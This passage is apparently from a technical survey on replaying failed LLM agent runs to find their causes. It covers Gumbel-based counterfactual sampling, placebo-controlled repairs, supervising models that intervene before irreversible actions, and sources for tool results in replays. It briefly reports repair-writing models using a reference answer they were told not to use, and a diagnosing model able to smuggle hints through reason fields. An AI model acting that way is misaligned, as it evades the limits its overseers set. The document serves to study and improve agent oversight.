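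The philosopher Michael Slote rejected this intuition, saying that the coin might have landed differently if the bet had been different. In one of Dorothy Edgington's examples, which Goodsell retells, your rival wins a lottery at odds of one in a million, and you could have scratched your nose a moment earlier. Slote seems committed to saying that if you had, your rival would almost certainly have lost.

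Goodsell nonetheless sides with Slote. He imagines infinitely many coins that cannot influence one another and that all happen to land heads. For any one of these coins, if the others had landed in a mixed pattern, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, it seems that this coin would still have landed heads. If the whole collection, including this coin, had landed in a mixed pattern, it seems that this coin might well have landed tails. But these two suppositions are equivalent, since one coin cannot change whether an infinite collection is mixed. If equivalent suppositions must have the same consequences, the two judgments cannot both be right, and Goodsell rejects the first. Some philosophers, including Kit Fine, would instead reject the principle about equivalent suppositions.

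This dispute has little bearing on a software random-number generator, because it concerns coin tosses whose outcomes nothing determines, while a generator's position determines its next number. The practical difficulty is that the changed action may alter how many numbers the program uses, and each later number would then be used for a different event than in the original run.

### Giving a language model the same luck

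A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns each possible token a probability, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, picks one at random. To ask what the model would have written with the same luck, the investigator has to separate the luck from the probabilities. Oberst and Sontag showed how to do this for sequential decisions in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied the method to text. The sampler picks

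the token t with the largest value of log p_t + g_t,

where p_t is the token's probability and g_t is a random number drawn for that token from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The investigator can then keep the numbers g_t and change the probabilities.

Suppose the reviewer's verdict is a single token, and it approves the one-line summary with probability 0.7 and the fuller message with probability 0.3. Each verdict's score is the natural log of its probability plus a random number, and the reviewer gives the verdict with the higher score. If the random numbers are 0.2 for "approve" and 0.5 for "reject", the scores after the one-line summary are −0.16 and −0.70, so the reviewer approves. After the fuller message they are −1.00 and 0.14, so it rejects. With random numbers of 1.5 and 0, it would have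 approved both.

Starting with the same seed is not enough to reproduce these numbers. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the altered text can differ in length from the original input, so the sampler would use the random numbers at different points. Their program therefore saves the generator's state at every token. If nobody saved it, the investigator can infer random numbers from the text, as Ravfogel and colleagues do in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, though, so this usually gives a range of possible alternatives.

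The answer also depends on how the sampler works. Suppose the reviewer can approve, escalate or reject, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a new message changes them to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. A different sampler might divide the range from 0 to 1 into segments as long as each option's probability, in that order, and draw a number to choose between them. A draw of 0.55 would first select "escalate" and then "reject", even though the new message raises the probability of "escalate" by a larger proportion than that of "reject". The Gumbel method rules out such a switch, a property called counterfactual stability. But the method describes the actual run only if the sampler worked that way, and is otherwise a reasonable convention.

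Reusing the random draw behind each token can also preserve the wrong feature of an action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose it had met a lion instead, and option 2 was to face the animal. Reusing the draw makes "2" more likely, although hiding was cautious and facing the lion would be reckless. The paper's method classifies the action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and carries that over instead. This suits agents better, but someone has to decide which features of an action count.

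### Why hosted models rarely repeat themselves

All of this requires control over the model's random numbers, which a company using a model through a provider's service seldom has. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the sampler always takes the most probable token, but it does not guarantee the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 distinct texts among 1,000 answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

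The same request can get different answers mainly because of other traffic on the server. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, can change the order in which numbers are added for each request. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the result slightly, which can change which token ranks first. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

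Other customers' traffic is like the coin in that the refund agent's message could not have affected it, so in principle the investigator should keep it fixed. But no one outside the provider can restore it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four comparable calls gave the same answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. An investigator working with a hosted model can therefore usually restore what happened before the decision from the record, but has to describe what follows as a range of outcomes.

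### This run, or runs like it

Rerunning with new random draws shows how often a change would help from this point onward, but even unlimited reruns can't show whether it would have helped this time. In the earlier example, the reviewer approves the one-line summary in 70 cases out of 100 and rejects the fuller message in 70. Given that the reviewer approved the summary in this run, the previous section's assumption about chance put the probability that it would have rejected the fuller message at 0.57. The Gumbel method gives the same figure, but the probability would be 0.7 if chance affected the reviewer's response to each message independently. The rates alone allow any value from 0.57 to 1, because the reviewer might have rejected the fuller message in anywhere from 40 to all 70 of the cases in which it approved the summary.

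For the question about runs in general, the main limit is the number of continuations. If a share p of n continuations succeed, a standard 95 percent range for the true success rate, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Continuations | Range if 60 percent succeed | Upper limit if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 to 88 percent | 43 percent |
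| 20 | 39 to 78 percent | 16 percent |
| 100 | 50 to 69 percent | 4 percent |

Five failures in a row do not show that a repair is useless. Comparing the repair with a placebo replay, which keeps the original action, adds uncertainty because both success rates are estimates. If 60 percent of continuations succeed with the change and 40 percent without it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about −10 to +50 percentage points with 20 continuations of each, and about 6 to 34 points with 100 of each.

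Sharing random numbers between the two sides can reduce this uncertainty, because both then get the same luck. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), sharing random numbers between models reduced the number of samples needed to compare them by up to 75 percent. The reduction may be smaller for agents, because after a few steps their runs may have diverged so far that the same random number affects quite different decisions.

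The continuations on each side must still be independent of one another. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, all five copies with the same seed continued the same way, so a hundred of them would have given no more information than one.

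## Choosing the action the agent should have taken

After restoring the run to the moment before the refund agent wrote to the reviewer, the investigator has to choose a specific action for the agent to take instead. The agent could have written a fuller summary, searched for the policy again, offered the customer 100 euros or refused the refund outright. These actions could lead to different outcomes, so a claim about what would have happened "if the agent had acted differently" means little until the investigator names one.

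### Five kinds of replacement

| Replacement | Example in the refund case | What a better outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Another draw from the same policy | The agent writes its message again | The agent often does better at this point |
| A correct action from an oracle | Someone who knows the cap picks the search that finds it | The run could still be saved from here |
| A minimal repair | "Shall I refund 400?" becomes "Shall I refund 100?" | A small edit here is enough |
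| An edited plan or message | A new instruction tells the agent to check the date of every policy page | Advice at this point helps |
| What a competent agent would have done | The agent notices the old date and searches again | Better conduct would have prevented the loss |

Sampling another action from the same agent cannot reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always sends one-line summaries, the new sample will also be a one-line summary, so the result will change little, however poor such summaries are.

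An oracle can expose an agent's habitual mistakes because it does not share them. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. In practice, a language model serves as the oracle. It receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution, and proposes a small correction to the first step without giving away the whole solution. The agents then carry on from there. If they still fail, the model corrects the second step instead, and so on until a run succeeds. The step whose correction led to success becomes the label. The researchers also created failures by corrupting successful runs. The two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled examples, which the researchers used to train a smaller model to find such steps.

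Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a model for K = 3 small corrections to each step except the last. A step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of them works:

responsibility of step i = max over k = 1, …, K of 1[the run succeeds with correction k].

The method chooses the working correction that changes the least text, measured mainly by how many words (strictly, tokens) stay in the same position. "Shall I refund 100?" keeps three of the four words in "Shall I refund 400?" and scores 0.75. "Please shall I refund 400?" scores 0 because every word has moved, although the question is the same. When the researchers dropped this preference, the edits grew but the share of repaired runs barely changed. A small edit is therefore not evidence that the step was at fault, though it does make the repair easier to interpret.

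The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, counting web searches for which a language model only predicted that the corrected run would succeed. For programming tasks, the researchers ran the corrected code. A manual check of repairs on two web benchmarks found precision of 91 and 86 percent.

Ma and colleagues run each edited plan or instruction three times. They consider the diagnosis validated if at least two runs succeed, and refuted if the agents mostly follow the edit but neither succeed nor get much closer to the answer. On the harder tasks, 58 to 67 percent of the diagnoses were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edit. A repair can therefore fail even when the diagnosis behind it is right. For example, one edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, which the web-browsing agent had no tool to do. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and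 improved the handling of PDFs, the same kind of edit solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to revise the diagnosis. It patches the suspected step, replays the run and treats a change from failure to success as evidence about where the error lies. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model as auditor.

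### Why a successful repair may not reveal a mistake

A repair can get credit for a success that was due to chance. Suppose again that the reviewer turns down the refund in three of ten reruns with the original one-line summary. If an investigator replaces the summary with an identical copy, a single replay prevents the loss 30 percent of the time. At least one of three replays does so 66 percent of the time, and at least two do so 22 percent of the time. An investigator who accepts a repair after any success in three tries would therefore usually blame the summary, even though nothing had changed. The risk is smaller when the rest of the run involves little chance, as when a program executes corrected code.

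Searching from the first step onward adds to the problem. If each replay has an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding by luck, a search through 20 steps has a 64 percent chance of finding a lucky success. It will then stop and label that step the decisive error.

Liao and Liang applied three such rules to trial runs of the agent that would carry out the repair. One rule accepted a repair after two successes in three replays, another after a single success, and the third at the earliest step where a replay succeeded. Because the rules do not rank the repairs they accept, the repairs they selected were worth 0.23 to 0.58 less in success probability than repairs chosen for their estimated net gain.

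Even a repair that works reliably may only make up for an earlier mistake. If the refund agent had searched for the policy again instead of asking the customer "Shall I refund 400?", it might have found the cap in time, but that doesn't make it wrong to ask a customer before paying.

The replacement can also be a worse decision that happens to turn out well. Refusing the refund without checking anything would have saved the shop 300 euros here, but as a general practice it would deprive customers of money they are owed. To conclude that the original action was wrong, the investigator needs a reason, independent of how this run ended, to prefer the alternative.

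### One replacement action and a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (October 2026) is designed to account for luck and also to limit how much advice a repair can contain. Its failures come from a simulated online shop where agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and correct stock records. As in the refund case, an outdated policy can appear alongside the current one. A program compares the final refunds, cancellations, stock changes and emails with the correct ones, so no model has to judge whether a run succeeded.

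Each test has five steps:

1. A diagnosing model reads the whole run and learns that it failed, but not why.
2. The model names one step and one replacement action.
3. The software executes the earlier actions again and checks that every result matches the record exactly.
4. The software carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times.
5. The software does the same five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

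The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo, in percentage points. This is the same as Liao and Liang's net gain, but here it is used to grade the model that made the diagnosis.

Without limits on text, a diagnosing model could write "the cap is 100 euros" in the reason field of a harmless action and leave the agent to act on it. The software therefore deletes text in fields meant for reasons and summaries. It shortens search queries and emails instead of deleting them, so they can still hold a few words, but the tools never repeat that text in their replies. The choice of action also conveys information, because making the agent open a particular document points it to something the diagnosing model picked out after reading the whole failed run.

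The benchmark contains 62 failures. A failure was included only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in no more than one of five replays from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. The scores therefore apply to mistakes that agents tended to repeat, and one small model produced 41 of the 62.

The chance of recovery varied greatly within these runs. Replaying the original action led to success 3.5 percent of the time from the first irreversible action and 27.7 percent of the time from randomly chosen steps. A placebo therefore has to start from the same step as the repair, since a single baseline for the whole run could be far off.

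The best of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63. Its replacement actions led to success 55.8 percent of the time, against 4.5 percent for the original actions at the same steps. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair.

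One 44-step run failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer, and it could be repaired at either of two steps. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which raised the number of successes from none to three of five. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which lowered the number from three of five to none, so it scored −60.

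*ReplayRCA* also tested models that had to replace the last action of every run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 under this rule, 17.1 points lower than the +45.2 it scored when it could choose any step. The drop shows that the last step is often too late for a repair, but not where the original mistake was. In the simulated shop, for example, the agent may already have paid the wrong refunds by then. On some older benchmarks, which score agreement with a label, naming the last step is right 67 to 96 percent of the time, according to work by Naagarajan and Streif that *ReplayRCA* cites. When models chose the last step freely, 90 percent of the continuations succeeded, because the models chose it mainly for runs that lacked one final action.

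Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Lin and colleagues ran placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step. *ReplayRCA* nevertheless presents its paired placebo as something earlier replay methods did not report. Lin and colleagues' control runs used a sampling temperature of 0.2 and their real repairs used 0, so the two differed in temperature as well as in the repair.

A high causal repair score doesn't identify the origin of a failure. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that doesn't read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund both count as successful diagnoses. That is reasonable for an operator who wants a correction that works, but an investigator who wants to know why the agent went wrong needs to find the mistake at step 5.

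### What the agent could have known

A replacement can also succeed because whoever chose it knew something the agent did not. To show what the agent should have done, a replacement may rely only on what the agent knew or could have found out. In the refund case, offering the customer 100 euros fails this test because the agent had never seen the cap. A second search passes if the agent had a reason to look further, such as an old date on the page. Courts apply a comparable standard of reasonable conduct to people.

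In the simulated household used in some of Liao and Liang's experiments, the object an agent needs may be inside a closed container. A planning program that can see inside every container may send the agent straight to the right drawer. That can rescue the run, but it uses information the agent lacks, and an agent that opened another drawer first did nothing wrong. The planner's action was the best candidate in 29 of 30 failures that they selected because some repair helped.

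They also asked a language model to choose a repair after reading the log. The success probability with its choices was 0.53 lower than with repairs selected through the agent's own trial runs. When the researchers told the model what the containers held, the gap fell to 0.19, so much of the original gap came from facts missing from the log.

A model that knows the correct answer may use it even if told not to. Bonagiri and colleagues gave the correct answer to the model that wrote their repairs, as a reference, and told it not to use the answer directly. Withholding the answer lowered scores by 21 percentage points on a benchmark of difficult web searches and by 6 points on a medical one, but did not lower them on arithmetic or programming tasks. The web results suggest that the answer guided the repairs despite the instruction. Zhang and colleagues also show their oracle the solution, so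 their labels have the same weakness as evidence about what the agent should have done, though they can still show that a run could have been saved.

People have similar difficulty ignoring an outcome they know. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those participants judged the reported ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. This effect is called hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey found a related effect, outcome bias, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Their participants rated decisions, such as a doctor's decision to operate, more highly when they turned out well, even though the decision-maker had the same information.

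Both biases could affect a review of the refund. Someone who knows about the overpayment may think the old date on the page was an obvious warning, which would be hindsight bias. They may also call the payment careless when they would have accepted the same decision if the policy had turned out to be current, which would be outcome bias. The investigator can partly guard against both by showing reviewers the run only up to the decision, without the outcome, and asking what they would do next. The investigator can then test their answers by replay.

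### Watching the run without knowing how it ends

*ReplayRCA* includes a very similar test. A supervising model watches a recorded run and, before every irreversible action, sees the history so far and the action the agent is about to take. The supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it, but can replace only one action per run. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 successful runs and did not tell the supervisors which runs had failed.

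A supervisor sees only what has happened so far, so a successful replacement shows that the available information was enough to choose a better action, at least for a model looking for mistakes. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate on the failing runs by 45.5 points, so many of these failures were preventable without hindsight. Each of the five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but in only one to eight of the 25 successful ones.

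Four models did both jobs, first diagnosing the 62 failures after the fact and then supervising the same runs live.

| Model | Causal repair, told that the run failed | Causal repair, watching live | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

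Only the loss of 14.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 23. This loss can't be attributed to hindsight alone, because the two conditions differ in several other ways. The diagnosing model read the run to the end, compared all its steps and gave one answer. The supervisor could intervene only before irreversible actions, and until it did, it had to decide at each one without knowing whether a better moment would come later. GPT-6.1 Sol made about nine such decisions per run.

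This last restriction probably explains little of the gap, since 90 percent of the steps that GPT-6.1 Sol chose after the fact were ones where a supervisor could have acted. The timing of its live interventions may matter more. In 40 percent of the failing runs, it intervened at an earlier step than the one it later chose as a diagnostician. In 81 percent of its interventions on these runs, it made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. Such interventions may fail because an agent can read the right page early on and still make the same mistake later.

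To isolate the effect of revealing the outcome, researchers would have to give a model the same part of the run and the same step to change, and vary only whether they tell it that the run failed. This would still measure how well the model repairs failures, so to measure hindsight bias they would also have to ask it whether the original action was reasonable.

### Who carries out the rest of the run

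How well a replacement action works still depends on what the agent does next. As the first section described, repairs that Liao and Liang selected using a larger model's trial runs raised the smaller agent's chance of success by 0.25 less than repairs selected using its own runs. More trials with the larger model did not close the gap. Repairs selected using 20 of the larger model's runs per candidate raised the smaller agent's chance of success by 0.63, about the same as repairs selected using one of the smaller agent's own. With five of its own runs, the increase was 0.82.

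A stronger model may succeed whichever action comes first, so its trials cannot show which action the weaker agent needs. The two models can also benefit from different repairs. The researchers ran new trials on 37 failures for which the models had favoured different candidates. The smaller model did better with its own earlier choice by 0.33, and the larger one did better with its own by 0.18. Because the researchers picked these cases for their disagreement, the trials show that such reversals happen but not how often.

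An updated version of the same agent can be an even worse guide. Liao and Liang trained the smaller agent for one round on repairs that had worked for it, then used the updated versions to choose repairs for the original. Those repairs were worth 0.55 to 0.60 less than those chosen with the original agent's own runs. The updated agents showed little preference between actions that made a large difference to the original. This matters for incident reviews because a company may have replaced the model by the time it investigates.

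The best action at a given step is often the same across models, but the best step to change often differs. In the household tasks, other models chose the same action as the smaller agent at 86 to 90 percent of the steps where a repair was worthwhile. The larger model agreed with the smaller agent about where to intervene in only 32 percent of runs, compared with 62 percent agreement between two separate halves of the smaller agent's own trials. Actions carried over less well between models on a simulated shopping site, where no single action was best for every model.

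These agents were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were simulated. On a customer-service benchmark, where even the best repairs added little, using another model to choose the repairs lowered the score by only 0.03. The size of the effect for the strongest current models is therefore uncertain.

To learn what would have happened in the refund run, an investigator should have the version of the agent that failed finish the run. If the shop has since changed models and wants to know whether a repair will help now, it should use the new version. Neither replay shows whether the replacement action was right. The original agent might find the current policy through a second search, misread it and still pay 400 euros. The replay would then show no benefit from searching again, even if a competent agent would have searched again.

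## What the tools would have returned

An investigator can change what a tool returned as well as what the agent did. In the refund run, the fault could lie with the search tool that returned the outdated policy page, with the agent's reading of the page, or with both. To find out, the investigator replaces the outdated page with the current one, keeps the same agent and lets the run continue.

Suppose the agent overpays in all ten continuations with the outdated page and in one of ten with the current page. Then the outdated page caused most of the failure. The one remaining overpayment is a reading error, because the current page showed the cap. If the agent instead overpaid in nine of ten with the current page, a better search tool would have helped very little.

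Even the first result does not show that the agent was blameless, since a careful reader might have noticed the old date. The investigator can test this by keeping the outdated text and moving its date to the top. If the agent then searches again, that shows it can act on the date when it sees it, and that the page's layout contributed to the failure.

An agent can also fail because of how a correct result is delivered to it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents run an engineering simulator that produces long reports. They receive each report either pasted into the conversation or as a table of contents from which they choose lines to read. Because the simulator always gives the same output for the same input, the researchers can check three things without a judge: whether the agent's simulation produced the correct value, whether that value appeared in anything the agent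 received, and whether the agent answered with it. If the second check fails, the agent never saw the value its simulation computed, and only a failure at the third check is a reading error.

Deleting a result, as *Bridge Evidence* does with search documents, tests something different from replacing it. Without the outdated page, the refund agent might find the current one next in the list, or it might find nothing useful and guess.

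### When the record is corrected but the world is not

Replacing the text of a search result can introduce a contradiction into the replay, even though a search changes nothing. If the agent searches again, the live tool may return the outdated page, and the agent will have seen two conflicting policies. When tools will run after the edit, it is safer to correct the page in a restored copy of the index and let the search tool find it there.

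The mismatch is more serious when the original error changed files or records. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when the project's files were reset to a correct state each time, but 36.5 percent when they inherited the files from earlier work. A replay that corrected only the agent's history would leave out the harm caused by the changed files.

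Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of history edit, all of which leave the environment as it was.

| Edit | Example in the refund case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | The current page replaces the outdated one | Would the agent have acted correctly if it had not seen the error? |
| Provenance swap | The same outdated rule comes from the customer, not the search tool | Did the agent rely on the rule because of its source? |
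| Placebo history | A page of equal length about delivery times replaces the policy | Did the content matter, or only the amount of text? |
| Counterfactual injection | The outdated page goes into a run that had refunded correctly | Is the page enough to cause the failure? |

The source of a claim can strongly affect whether a model corrects it. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent might therefore question a 400-euro limit that a customer mentions but accept the same limit from a search tool.

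### One new search with several possible results

Once the agent acts differently, the investigator has to supply results for tool calls that the original run never made. ZenML, a company whose software replays agent runs, offers four sources: recorded results, fixed results written in advance, live tools and model-generated responses. An investigator can also run the real tool in a restored sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

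A replay's result can depend on whether the search tool returns what it would have returned on the day of the failure or what it returns today. Suppose the investigator makes the refund agent search again before it writes to the reviewer, but lets it choose the query. In ten continuations, it uses a new query six times and repeats the original four times. On the day of the failure, the new query would have found the current page and the original query the outdated one. The agent follows whichever page it reads, so with that day's results it would follow the outdated page in four of the ten continuations. The shop has since deleted that page, so with today's results it would follow it in none.

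| Source of the search result | Overpayments avoided |
|---|---|
| Recorded results, dropping runs with a new query | 0 of 4 |
| Closest recorded result | 0 of 10 |
| Live search today | 10 of 10 |
| Search on a restored copy of that day's index | 6 of 10 |
| Model that has read only the transcript | Depends on what it invents |

Only the search on the restored index gives the right figure for what a second search would have achieved that day.

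Before choosing a source for a call's result, the investigator should know whether the call is a read or a write. A read, such as looking up an order, returns information without changing anything, though earlier actions may affect its result. A write, such as a payment or a deletion, changes something. Some reads return outside facts that the agent could not have influenced, such as the exchange rate at noon. The investigator should keep these facts fixed but match them to the time of the call. If the altered run makes the call ten minutes later, it needs the later rate. A market price is no longer an outside fact if the agent's own order is large enough to move it.

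### Recorded results

A recorded result is valid when the agent makes the same call and nothing that affects the result has changed since the recorded call. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second condition with a coding agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. A cache that matches only the command would return the old contents on the second read.

Their cache, built to speed up training, therefore compares the whole sequence of earlier tool calls. It can ignore calls that developers have marked as reads, because reads cannot change what later calls return. Up to 70 percent of calls had a match in the cache, since several attempts at one task often repeat the same steps. Continuations from the same point in a failed run could share results the same way.

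A new query has no recorded result, and a slightly reworded query may not match one either. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, finds the eight most similar recorded calls and has a model write a plausible response from them. *Firefly* (2026) uses a model to judge how close the match is. It returns the recorded output if the calls mean the same thing, adapts it if they differ in a minor detail such as the file format, and otherwise returns an error. Of the responses that reached its agents, 78.9 percent were exact copies of real outputs.

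Close matches are risky in an investigation because a small difference may be the one under test. In the example, "refund policy" and "current refund policy" return different pages. An artificial error is no better, because the real search would have returned something and the agent may give up after an error.

The strictest option is to stop the replay at any unrecorded call. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it* recommends recorded results for tools with side effects and treats a missing result as useful because it shows that the agent departed from the original run. But the investigator cannot then drop the stopped runs from the count. In the example, that would leave only the four runs in which the agent repeated its original search, and the repair would appear worthless.

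Missing results may also be common. In *Firefly*, 75.8 percent of calls in successful runs exactly matched the calls in a reference solution, while 66.8 percent of calls in failed runs differed from the cached calls in major ways. An investigator has a recording of the failed run, so a repair that works is likely to make the agent depart from the recorded calls.

### Live tools

A live tool can answer new queries, but it answers from today's data. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this matters for web tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. The researchers rechecked the claims in the agents' unchanged work against the web pages it cited. The average score fell from 68.98 to 63.01 percent after 20 days and to 61.42 percent after 30. New runs by the agents showed no such decline, so the change came from the web.

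Search results can change even when the pages do not, because the provider may update its ranking without notice. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) therefore advises researchers to save the raw search responses. The organisation may also have fixed the source of the error since the failure. In the refund example, the shop has deleted the outdated page, so no overpayments occur in replays with live search, even when the agent repeats its original query.

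A live search restricted to pages published before the failure can still return later content. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark, uses such a filter to keep later content out of its scoring, and saves each response for reuse. But *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, found that later content got through this kind of filter when it had a model forecast 150 prediction-market questions whose answers were already known. With the filter alone, the model beat the market's prices at the cutoff date by 0.052 on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. With a stored snapshot of the web from before the cutoff, it only matched the market, which suggests that the extra accuracy came from leaked information.

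The snapshot restored the pages but not the way a search engine would have ranked them at the time. It slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent later. This matters for the refund, where the original failure may have happened because the search engine ranked the current page below the outdated one.

Tool calls that change real systems are a more immediate danger. ZenML warns that its default setting passes calls through to the real tools, so replaying a refund pays the customer again. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this by using mock tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

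### Restored sandboxes

If the investigator can restore everything the tool depends on, running the real tool in a sandbox is usually the best choice. The tool can answer new queries using data from the day of the original run, and writes affect only the copy. If the agent refunds 100 euros and then checks the order, the sandbox shows 100 euros refunded.

Until recently, restoring a sandbox often took long enough to discourage repeated replays. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) made it much faster by saving only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. On coding tasks, each step changed on average 12.2 percent of the program's memory and about 0.005 percent of the file data. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top for later ones, so it can restore the files by switching back to the earlier layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the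 running program and can start new copies from it that share unchanged memory.

DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, while the agent was waiting for the language model anyway, and 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore one. Of two existing systems, E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore, and CubeSandbox took 840 and 644. Copying the files back, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. Managing checkpoints took up 39 to 51 percent of total running time with the older methods and 1 to 2 percent with DeltaBox. At DeltaBox's speeds, most of the time spent on a hundred continuations goes to running the agent rather than restoring its environment.

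DeltaBox restores files and memory together because restoring only one can produce another state that could never have occurred. If the files are restored but the program keeps running, its memory still holds contents that are no longer on disk. The copied memory includes the position of any random-number generator, so an investigator who wants independent continuations must give each copy a new seed.

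A local checkpoint cannot undo changes on someone else's server. Dong and colleagues say that repeating a package download is harmless, but that reversing a write to a remote database needs the remote service's cooperation. The refund agent's payments would therefore have to go to a test version of the payment service. If there is none, the investigator can write a substitute that returns a realistic confirmation and records the payment in the sandbox, so that later lookups show the payment.

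### Simulated tools

When running the real tool is unsafe, a model or a specially written program can simulate its response. The simulator needs the right information as well as the right style. The refund transcript contains only the outdated policy, so a model given nothing else might invent a new limit or repeat the old one, which would make the second search look useless.

Simulated responses can look real and still have this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a simulator that OpenAI built to predict how new models would behave in coding work. The simulator could look up the original conversation and a database of past tool calls and responses. A second model, shown one real and one simulated ending, had difficulty distinguishing them. When OpenAI used the simulator with a model already in use, various kinds of behaviour appeared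 at rates similar to those in real use. That supports using the simulator to estimate how often a behaviour occurs across many runs. But in a single investigation, a convincing policy page with the wrong cap could reverse the conclusion.

Simulators are much worse at writes than at reads. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the exact state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the output and the resulting state. The models got the state right 99 to 100 percent of the time on average when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36 to 72 percent for calls that changed one item and at most 4 percent for those that changed five.

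The agent would not see many of these errors at first. When four of the models got the state wrong for calls that changed at least three items, they still gave exactly the right message 50 to 64 percent of the time. A simulated payment tool could likewise report "refund completed" but leave the order marked as unpaid, and the agent might then pay again.

The test was strict, since some changes included clock times that a model could not know. The main results are for models from early 2026 with their reasoning mode off, and current models may do better. Still, when the investigator has the tool's code and starting state, as these models did, running the code is the obvious choice.

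A program written to imitate the tool can keep the tool's state consistent. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested such programs for 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 real interactions, starting from the same state each time. Their responses were about three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline simulator, which tended to give generic error messages. The wording of an error can affect a replay. The refund agent would know what to do next after reading "amount exceeds the 100-euro cap", but not after reading "request failed".

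Imperfect simulation can still support a rough judgment of success. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7 percent of successes when the agents had used real tools and 91.3 percent when they had used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5 percent of failures in both cases. An investigator should therefore use the same simulator for the repair and the placebo, though the simulator's errors may not cancel out if the repair leads to more simulated calls.

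### Choosing a source for a single call

For each tool call after the change, the investigator can go through these steps in order and stop at the first that applies:

1. If the call is a write, keep it away from the live service. Run it in a restored sandbox or a test version of the service, or use a substitute that records its effects for later reads.
2. If it asks for an outside fact, return the value that was true at that moment in the replayed run, from the record or a dated source.
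3. If it is another read, and both the call and all relevant earlier writes match the record, return the recorded result.
4. If the call is new or an earlier write has changed, run the real tool on a restored copy of the data.
5. If there is no such copy, use a dated archive or the live tool, but first repeat some recorded calls. If their results have changed, the source is not a reliable guide to the past.
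6. If no real source is usable, simulate the response from known facts, and try each plausible answer where the facts run out.

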